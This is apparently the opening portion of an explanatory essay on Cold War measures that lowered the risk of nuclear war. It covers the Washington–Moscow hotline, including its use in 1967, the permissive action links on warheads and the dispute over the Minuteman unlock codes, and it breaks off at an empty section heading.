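# Cold War measures that lowered the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe, and their counterparts for AI

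## What dangers were these measures meant to reduce?

During the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons and kept many of them ready to fire at short notice. From 1962 onward, they adopted practical measures to make nuclear war less likely, none of which required either government to give up its arsenal or start trusting the other. These measures were a direct communications link between the two capitals, coded locks on warheads, rules for warships meeting at sea, advance notice of missile launches and exercises, lower readiness to launch, and eventually deep cuts in the number of weapons.

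### Why both arsenals stood ready to fire

Both governments relied on deterrence, discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat only works if enough weapons survive an enemy's first strike. In the 1950s, American planners had reason to doubt that enough of theirs would. A study by RAND, a research institute working for the US Air Force, described the bomber force as a fairly small set of easily damaged, thinly defended targets, and predicted that the Soviet Union would have intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961.

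The Air Force tried to solve the problem by preparing its bombers to take off quickly. According to an official history from Air Force Global Strike Command, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, and his staff set out to keep a third of the aircraft loaded on the ground with crews ready for immediate takeoff. The alert began on 1 October 1957. Air Force Magazine's *Scramble* (2015) reports that 11% of the 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers were on alert that year, and that the share reached 33% by 1960. All alert aircraft were due to leave within 15 minutes. Being ready to launch within minutes of an order is called high alert.

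The large number of weapons also had other causes. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet-led conventional (non-nuclear) forces. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) explains that this promise was much harder to keep if Washington simply accepted that each side could destroy the other. War planning also increased the demand for weapons. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the first unified American nuclear war plan had 1,043 aim points. Planners assigned enough weapons to reach an average 85% assurance of delivery, although the high command had asked for at least 75%.

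The evidence about Soviet views comes largely from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists as the Soviet Union was ending. They recalled that Soviet leaders were convinced the Americans meant to stay ahead, and that the missile industry was powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces wanted, though the Pentagon official who sponsored the study was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role. Nearly all of those interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos were thinly covered and close together. Soviet commanders concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for use before the Soviet Union could attack them.

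These men may have remembered selectively, and they had reasons to describe their own side as defensive. But American plans did include an option to pre-empt, which meant striking first if intelligence indicated that the other side was about to attack. Soviet plans did too, until the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev renounced the option in 1980. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, one specialist attributed the Soviet leaning toward pre-emption to doubt that the country's communications, launch controls and missiles could survive an attack. Others insisted that pre-emption was never official doctrine. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

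So two governments that apparently did not want this war had each prepared to start it if it seemed to be coming anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose a leader expects losses of 100 if the enemy strikes first, 50 if he strikes first himself, and none if peace holds. Striking first then reduces his expected losses once he thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. If striking first would only cut his losses from 100 to 95, he would have to be more than 95% sure. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems close, and the way to achieve it is to shrink the advantage of striking first. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, objects that the usual version of this calculation leaves out how the leader expects peace to go. This matters because if he expected to lose 20 even under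 continued peace, his threshold in the first case would drop from 50% to under 40%.

*Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) contrasted forces that can survive an attack with forces that depend on warning. A country whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground has to consider launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands. If it fires on a false report, it starts a war, but if it waits and the report is true, it may have nothing left to fire. A country with missiles in submarines or hardened silos has time to check the report, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic too.

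### Five pathways to nuclear war

A pathway is one of the distinct ways in which nuclear war could start. Analysts divide them up differently. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses four, while Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish 14 scenarios. Five are enough to place the Cold War measures:

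- Deliberate attack. A government decides to strike first, without any false belief that missiles are already on the way, because it expects to gain or to lose less than by waiting.
- Escalation from a crisis or a conventional war. Fighting or confrontation grows until someone uses a nuclear weapon, whether or not anyone intended it to go that far. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, recalls a particular Cold War worry: conventional operations might look like the prelude to a strike on the enemy's leadership and leave it with a "use it or lose it" choice. Western navies hunting submarines near the Soviet Union's northern bases could have had this effect without meaning to.
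- False alarm. A faulty component, a human mistake or a misread exercise convinces leaders that an attack is under way, and they "retaliate" against a country that has done nothing.
- Unauthorised use. Someone who physically holds a weapon uses it without a valid order. The obvious case is a rogue officer, though analysts often add thieves and terrorists.
- Accident. A weapon goes off because of a crash, a fire or a mechanical failure. Baum and colleagues note that this has never happened. They add that an accidental explosion on another country's soil would be especially easy to mistake for an attack.

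The term "inadvertent war" applies to more than one danger on this list. It covers wars started by leaders who wrongly believe they are under attack, and wars that grow out of an incident nobody planned. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as examples of events a nation might mistake for an attack.

The pathways also reinforce each other. In a crisis there are more incidents of most kinds, and leaders are readier to believe the worst about each one. Baum and colleagues express the yearly risk as the sum of two products, and tension raises all four numbers involved. The first product is the yearly rate of threatening events multiplied by the chance that any one of them provokes a deliberate first strike. The second is the yearly rate of false beliefs in an attack multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to a launch.

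The risk that a false alarm leads to war can be lowered by reducing either the number of alarms or the chance that leaders act on one. If, for example, there were five serious false alarms a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a launch, the yearly risk would be about one in 2,000, and halving either figure would halve it. Schelling thought people paid too little attention to the decision to launch. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." He allowed that keeping armed bombers constantly in the air might cause more accidents and still lower the danger of accidental war, because the bombers would survive a surprise attack and nobody would have to rush the decision.

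Gavin argues that the strategists of the 1950s based their fears on two misreadings of history. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was a tactical surprise, but it followed a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew could well end in war. And most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices, not from mobilisation timetables running out of control, as the strategists believed. Jervis finds it hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began. On this view, wars come mainly from political conflict, and technical fixes can make only a small difference.

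This argument is strong for wars in general but weaker for nuclear war. Hardly any government would choose a war that would destroy it, so deliberate choice, the usual cause of war, should be rarer, and unusual causes should make up more of the remaining risk. Jervis concedes that when a war would be enormously damaging, it is hard to see how it could start unless one side thinks it inevitable and prefers to go first. A Cold War commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise held that the superpowers had substantially solved the problem of deterring deliberate attack. Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the total risk by pathway. Baum and colleagues built their model for this purpose but declined to fill in the probabilities because that would have taken too much guesswork. The gap matters because completely closing one pathway would lower the total risk only by that pathway's share.

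### What each measure addressed

Several of the measures were formal agreements. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2020), from the Italian international affairs institute IAI, describes the agreements of 1971, 1972, 1987, 1988 and 1989 as efforts to close pathways to accidental nuclear war, alongside the treaties that limited weapons. The measures match the pathways only roughly, since some apply to more than one.

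| Measure | Date | Main pathway addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | 1963 | Escalation from a crisis; also false alarm and accident |
| Coded locks on warheads (permissive action links) | From 1962 | Unauthorised use |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 | Escalation from a naval encounter |
| Advance notice of launches and exercises | From 1971, widened in 1988 | False alarm |
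| Lower alert | 1991 | False alarm, accident and unauthorised use |
| Deep cuts | Treaties of 1987 and 1991 | Deliberate attack, where the cuts remove weapons suited to a first strike |

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The naval rules and advance notices are confidence-building measures, which share information or set rules of conduct to help each side avoid misreading the other, without limiting weapons.

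Deep cuts are the hardest measure to fit in the table, because their clearest effect is on how bad a war would be. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first printed in 1960, treats reducing the likelihood of war and reducing its "scope and violence" as separate aims. Serving one can work against the other. Schelling saw some virtue in a missile that could destroy a city but was too inaccurate to hit enemy silos, because it would be useless for disarming an opponent and so would give nobody a reason to shoot first. More missiles of that kind might make war less likely but worse. Cutting warheads might make war less destructive but more likely, if those left were easy to destroy on the ground. Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1986), in *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War*, wanted people to ask first how any proposed increase or reduction would change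 the probability of war.

Even a measure meant to make nuclear war less likely can lower one risk and raise another. Baum and colleagues note that high alert is supposed to strengthen deterrence but also makes an accidental launch more likely. Whether it helps on balance depends on the relative size of the two risks, which is unknown.

### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

Yearly risk is the probability that a specified catastrophe begins within one year, given that it has not happened before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The catastrophe has to be specified because one nuclear explosion in a war and an all-out exchange between superpowers have different probabilities, and people who quote a figure for "nuclear war" do not always say which they mean.

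Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once over a stated number of years. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an illustrative yearly risk of 1%, the chance of a hundred safe years in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is about 63%. It is less than 100% because some of the risk falls in years after a first catastrophe has already happened. Over a decade, the same yearly risk comes to a little under 10%, which is why such a danger can look tolerable to a government thinking about its own term in office.

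The real yearly risk was surely higher in some years than in others. The formula still works if each year has its own p and the chances of a safe year are multiplied together. It is much harder to determine how large the yearly risk of nuclear war was, and estimates differ widely.

### Living with the danger or removing it

The Cold War measures were meant to reduce the danger of nuclear catastrophe without abolishing the weapons or ending the rivalry that gave governments a reason to use them. Hostile governments could agree to the measures out of self-interest, because each stood to lose from a war that began by mistake. Schelling suspected that open distrust made such bargains easier, since neither side then had to pretend to trust the other.

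Indefinite management keeps a danger's yearly risk low for as long as the danger lasts but doesn't remove its source, so some risk remains every year. The Belfer Center commentary, despite its confidence about deliberate attack, said that reliance on deterrence "entails an ever-present possibility of catastrophe". Schelling called stabilised deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, but he did not think that disarming would bring the risk to zero either. Countries that had given up their weapons could build them again, and a small lead would matter a lot when everyone was starting from almost nothing. A race to rearm could therefore be more violent than the original arms race.

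## Did the Washington–Moscow hotline help leaders in a crisis?

In October 1962 the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in Cuba, American warships were blockading the island, and the two leaders were bargaining by telegram. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. Embassy staff translated it and cabled it to Washington, where the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. local time, according to the telegram printed as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The letter took about eleven and a half hours to reach the White House, allowing for the seven-hour time difference.

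Two days later Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy answered the broadcast because the official text still hadn't reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). The White House made his answer public about half an hour before the State Department cabled it to Moscow. Broadcasting was fast, but it forced both men to bargain in front of their own publics and allies, and neither could use it to explain a stray aircraft in confidence. The crisis ended peacefully despite the slow official messages, but such delays can leave a leader answering a position the other side has already dropped.

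### The agreement of 1963

The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, suggested it to officials in Washington. In 1962 both governments included better communications in their plans for general disarmament, but Moscow would not agree to that item separately from the rest of its plan. After the crisis, the United States proposed several small measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. On 20 June 1963 they signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* to set up the link.

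The hotline used teleprinters, machines that type out text sent from a distance, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own messages and served as a backup if the cable failed. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so each government gave the other four teleprinters with the sender's alphabet, Latin or Cyrillic.

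The two governments also had to encrypt the messages without trusting each other. The Soviet Union bought the encoding machines from the United States at cost. Each government made the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy to send home.

According to Simon and Simon, officials chose text because they worried that a telephone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A leader reading a printed message could take time over it and consult advisers. The memorandum required each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it didn't require the leader to answer.

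According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, American operators sent the first test message on 30 August 1963. It was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which contains every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Operators then tested the line every day. A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, one from each country, which came into service in 1978 with the cable as a backup. A 1984 agreement added fax, which let leaders exchange images as well as text from 1986. Email, chat and video followed. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, use a similar system for routine notifications but are separate from the leaders' line.

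### Six days in June 1967

The first serious use came in the Six-Day War, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while the United States supported Israel. (The Arms Control Association counts an earlier use, when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war describes the Soviet message of 5 June 1967 as the first of substance.)

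Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent the first message, through ordinary diplomatic channels, to the Soviet foreign minister at 5:25 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, about an hour after President Lyndon Johnson heard of the fighting. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first hotline message at 7:47, and it arrived at the Pentagon at 7:59. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a web page that lists all the messages, adds that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House once he learned that it ended at the Pentagon.

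Text prevents some misunderstandings, but evidently not all. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, helped with the replies and gave his recollections in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* the following year. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message used that form of address, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

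In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the attack. American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. Simon and Simon report that this time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined in, learned that they had not, and dropped the accusation from its media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry, so American officials kept trying to disprove a charge that Moscow had already checked.

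The best-known success came on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American naval ship USS *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. The American fleet sent armed aircraft towards the scene before Washington knew who the attackers were. Soviet observers could have thought these planes were joining the war against Egypt. According to the official documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, operators sent Johnson's explanation at 11:17 a.m. and Moscow received it at 11:24. Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to the Egyptian president. His answer arrived at 12:23, 66 minutes after Johnson's message was sent. Thompson called it "a very successful use of the hot line" and thought it had made a big impression on the Russians.

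The same documents suggest that the success was smaller than it seems. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes' only purpose was to investigate, although the fleet commander had authorised the pilots to destroy the attackers if necessary. A State Department official had telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15, and the commander had ordered the strike aircraft back at 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message went out. The hotline quickly carried an explanation from one leader to the other, which was valuable, but by then the planes were no longer much of a danger.

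The most frightening exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", "including military", and that these might lead to a clash between the superpowers. Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m. and Washington received it at 8:52, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. A translator had a first version ready at 9:00, and Johnson had it at 9:05. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

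Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm one anyway, saying that Israel had promised to stop and asking Moscow to press Syria. He also approved McNamara's proposal to turn the American fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Saunders reports in *Memorandum for the Record* that the CIA director, Richard Helms, reasoned that Soviet submarines were watching the fleet and would tell Moscow at once. Johnson could therefore make a threat by moving the fleet, without putting it in writing. Six messages passed in a little over three hours, while an American official pressed the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Tension eased as the fighting stopped.

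### How much difference did it make?

Two weeks later, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said that together they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon compared the messages with American archives and histories of Soviet policy, and found that the evidence only partly supports Johnson's claim. Moscow did not use the line from 12 May to 4 June, when a direct exchange might have helped to prevent the war. Once the war began, Moscow used it not only to clear up misunderstandings but also to state bargaining positions, blame the other side's allies and issue an ultimatum.

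Simon and Simon also suspect that Kosygin's first message was a delaying tactic, drafted before the war. It had no urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. During an earlier inspection, Kosygin had also asked how the machine worked because he might soon need it. Their suspicion is plausible but unproven, and they allow that Moscow may not have known what was happening at the front.

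The criticism that the hotline was a poor place to bargain has firmer support. On 6 June Johnson proposed a UN resolution combining a ceasefire with withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and meanwhile the Soviet ambassador in New York accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson thought Washington would probably have agreed to include withdrawal, which Moscow wanted. Although the leaders could reach each other in minutes, the Soviet government could not keep its own negotiator up to date. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders had settled the matter by the time the two men met.

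Without the hotline, 8 June would probably have gone much the same, since the Soviet embassy already had the news and the planes had orders to return. The line's effect on 10 June is harder to judge. If Kosygin had sent his warning through an embassy, much of its deadline could have passed before it arrived. He might instead have issued it publicly, which would have made it harder to retreat from. Or he might not have sent it at all, in which case the line enabled a threat that he would not otherwise have made. But the line also let Johnson answer within the hour with facts about the ceasefire, and the fleet's turn east would have looked more alarming without a calm message alongside it. On balance, the line probably made 10 June somewhat safer, though Johnson's restraint and the end of the fighting mattered more, and he could have shown the same restraint by telegram.

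The 1967 hotline was also too slow to settle a false alarm already in progress. The quickest answer Johnson got on 10 June reached him 35 minutes after he had approved his own message, and a Soviet intercontinental missile needed only about half an hour to reach the United States. A president who wanted to ask Moscow whether a reported attack was real would have had to decide whether to launch before he could read the reply. The line could still calm a crisis that lasted hours or days, which could make leaders less ready to believe a false alarm. Later technology removed most of the transmission delay, but a leader under apparent attack would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

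Most of this evidence comes from the 1967 war. Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used the line, but only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars. Richard Nixon used it during the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, according to the Arms Control Association, and Ronald Reagan's administration used it several more times. Neither government has published a full list. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. He was well placed to know, but his government was then seeking to improve the line, and outsiders can't check his claim without the messages.

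### When the other side doesn't answer

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998, and in 2008 they agreed to set up another between their defence ministries. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows how little Washington has been able to rely on such contacts. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. That was an ordinary diplomatic call, so it is better evidence of how Beijing tends to respond than of how well the leaders' line works. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on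 the defence link, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese officials below the top leadership can't safely talk to a foreign government until the leaders have settled their position, which may take days. Beijing also tends to see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. And it suspects that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to operate close to China, since Washington could count on using it to defuse a confrontation. The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" in their title refers to this last worry.

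The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a military confrontation before the American election, and General Mark Milley, the senior American officer, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Retired officers and scholars had helped by passing Beijing's fears to the Pentagon through informal contacts. Beijing seems to have been more willing to talk than in 2023 because it thought an attack might be coming and wanted to hear that it was not. Moscow was similarly willing in June 1967. Kosygin's side asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. A hotline can help two governments avoid a war that both fear starting by accident, but it helps much less when one of them sees an advantage in not answering.

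### The line in 2025 and 2026

Public evidence about the Washington–Moscow line is now thin. Simon and Simon described it in 2017 as still used and valued. The historian Bernd Greiner, interviewed for DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), said outsiders could not know whether anyone had used it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because governments don't disclose such contacts. He was more worried that diplomatic and military communication between the United States and Russia had almost completely stopped.

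The two governments are clearly still in contact. The presidents spoke by telephone on 9 October 2026, and the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they keep assuring each other that they are ready to talk at any moment, according to *Песков* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. In August Peskov had said that the two countries' intelligence services stay in touch even at the most difficult times, according to *Песков рассказал о контактах спецслужб России и США* (2026) from the state news agency, РИА Новости. Neither statement covers the hotline, and its present technical condition is not clear from the public record.

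## How did coded locks guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons?

In 1960, there was a real danger that someone far below the national leaders could fire a nuclear weapon without permission at NATO air bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist who toured the bases with a congressional committee, used to describe seeing an aircraft on alert, on a runway in Germany or Turkey, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and working American nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* retells this story with the caveat that the details are hazy, but official records support its main point.

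American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. In 1958 officials assured Congress that the warheads would be kept apart from the allied aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard, and the practice began that July. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, protested that nobody had told it in time. Some allied missiles had a "two-key" system, in which an American officer held one of the keys. Ramey judged in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that this gave the United States joint custody at most.

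### Always and never

Armed forces want a nuclear weapon to work every time a valid order arrives and never at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never problem. It is hard because most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. For example, a lock that stops an officer from using a weapon without authorisation will also stop an officer who has a valid order but hasn't received the code.

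The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, held that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. If an enemy destroyed a headquarters, he said, American troops might be unable to fire their own weapons, and the country could be "disarmed in effect". He accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but was wary of them on weapons that only Americans could reach.

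Lemnitzer had reason to worry about communications, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. But if one weapon in twenty never got its code, an enemy would still have almost as much to fear, whereas a single unauthorised explosion could start a war. The Chiefs' argument is strongest where many weapons depend on the same headquarters, because one bomb could then stop all of them from getting their codes.

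### From the European tour to the order of June 1962

A subcommittee led by Representative Chet Holifield made the tour in November and December 1960. At the 1962 hearing Holifield said that in practice the allies had the weapons and the Americans had "just a token custody". He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers would seize the weapons. The subcommittee recommended putting a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), on every weapon in NATO Europe.

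Its report reached Washington just as John F. Kennedy took office. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Three official committees studied the question in 1961. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that some of the committees wanted no lock because they considered guards and procedures sufficient. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, one committee, led by the retired general Earl Partridge, was satisfied with the safeguards on weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces.

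The shipments resumed before the locks were ready. On 1 May 1962, officials told the Joint Committee that about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe, bringing the number for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. They said the locks would come later, starting with the Jupiter missiles. They argued that Washington could not refuse to supply the warheads after encouraging the allies to buy the aircraft and missiles. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) also records that they wanted to avoid detailed publicity about American custody of the warheads until the locks had made it more effective.

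Later that month Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a review of the options. He listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping an individual "psychotic";
- meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

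Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly dealt with the first. No lock then available could fully achieve the last, because that required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. But he believed the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and deter troops from acting on their own. The narrowest option cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The widest cost $23.4 million and covered every American nuclear weapon committed to NATO in Europe, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters.

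Kennedy chose the widest option on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). This went further than Holifield had intended, and he objected that locks on American ships could cause delay and would solve no problem, since those weapons were completely in American hands. His objection applies to locks meant to keep out foreigners, but it doesn't address Wiesner's third aim, which concerned American forces too.

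### How the locks worked

The coded switch began as a safety device. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until they detected the motion of a real flight. These sensors would not work for demolition charges, which never fly, so Don Wilkes of Sandia invented a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960, and after his trip to Europe he saw that it could also keep allied troops from using a weapon until the Americans supplied the code. The engineers called it a "prescribed action link", but Stevens recalls that the armed services insisted on calling it a "permissive action link".

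The 1962 programme used different hardware for different weapons. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. A mechanical combination lock was used on bombs that could not easily take the switch. It covered the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb would not work. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

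The first coded switches took a single four-digit code, which crews had to enter on the ground. A later type let aircrews enter the code from the cockpit. By about 1980 some weapons had switches with several six-digit codes, so that commanders could release some weapons and leave others locked. Longer codes are harder to guess, but the number of guesses a lock allows matters just as much. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) notes that the early combination locks allowed unlimited attempts. More advanced switches shut themselves off after repeated wrong entries.

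Sandia also had its own staff try to defeat the switches. Outside specialists spent about two weeks trying to find the code of a prototype and failed, but John Kane, who worked in the same division as Wilkes, then found a way. Stevens says this grew into a regular practice of assigning engineers to attack their colleagues' designs. Some later weapons could also be disabled. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a command that disables critical parts of the warhead, and protection systems that may do the same when they detect tampering.

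The same manual describes the locks only as a way to "delay" unauthorised people. Blair (2014), a former missile officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, explains in *Mad Fiction* that official assessments estimate how long it would take to get around each device. A lock therefore gives guards and troops time to recover a stolen weapon, and is much less useful if nobody is trying to recover it.

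### Where the locks were missing

Even in Europe the work took years. The 1962 plan was to finish by August 1964, and in March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority. Batteries and chargers caused problems in the field, and Stevens remembers extreme resentment among some in the military, who thought civilians had forced unreliable equipment on them. At least fifteen years after Kennedy's order, some artillery shells, demolition charges and short-range missiles still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

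The order also left out most of the weapons that would have been used in an all-out nuclear war, because it applied only to NATO commands. The bombs carried by long-range bombers did have locks. Blair writes that these were active in storage, but that crews set them to zero when they loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft. The crews then relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. This arrangement would have hindered someone who stole a bomb from a depot much more than someone who took one from a loaded aircraft.

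During the Cold War, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from ashore, because a submerged submarine might lose contact with headquarters just when it needed the code. The Navy instead required several officers to act together to launch a missile. Blair reports that in the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over a transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order.

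Kennedy's order covered American weapons that British forces would deliver, but not weapons that Britain built. The Royal Air Force's last free-fall nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, had a key-operated switch and no coded lock.

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Minuteman missiles were the main part of the American land-based force from the 1960s. The National Park Service records that Blair, who helped to run them, served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a launch officer. He later claimed that until 1977 the eight-digit code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about the locks at the time.

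In a document prepared for Congress, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever "been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist included turning a switch but not entering a code. The 1978 edition was the first to mention an unlock code and added a step for entering one. Blair also quoted the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The history described a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the order to fire.

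These documents are strong evidence that Blair was right about the practice. The denial may be true in a narrow sense, if the Air Force did not count a row of zeros as a code, but a code that every crew knows gives no more protection than having no code.

The other half of the popular story, that Strategic Air Command quietly defeated locks McNamara had ordered, is less certain, though Elliott repeats it. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still waiting for a feasibility report that August before making a decision. If McNamara did order the locks, he probably did so later.

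Even with the codes set to zeros, one officer could not start a war alone. It took two people to launch, and Blair explains that if only one crew of two tried, the missiles would wait at least half an hour, during which any of the squadron's other four crews could veto the launch. A technical barrier against a larger conspiracy came in 1977, because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep on duty, and the command needed something to make up for having only one person watching the controls.

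### What is known of Soviet controls

There is much less public evidence on Soviet locks. Blair writes that the Soviet leadership refused to authorise generals in advance to launch, because doing so went against a political culture of top-down control. This reduced the danger of unauthorised use but made the force more vulnerable to an attack on the leaders. According to Blair, Moscow responded by digging deep command bunkers and building a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. It also followed the United States in preparing to launch on warning, and tight central control gave its leaders another reason to hurry.

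### Locks and accidents

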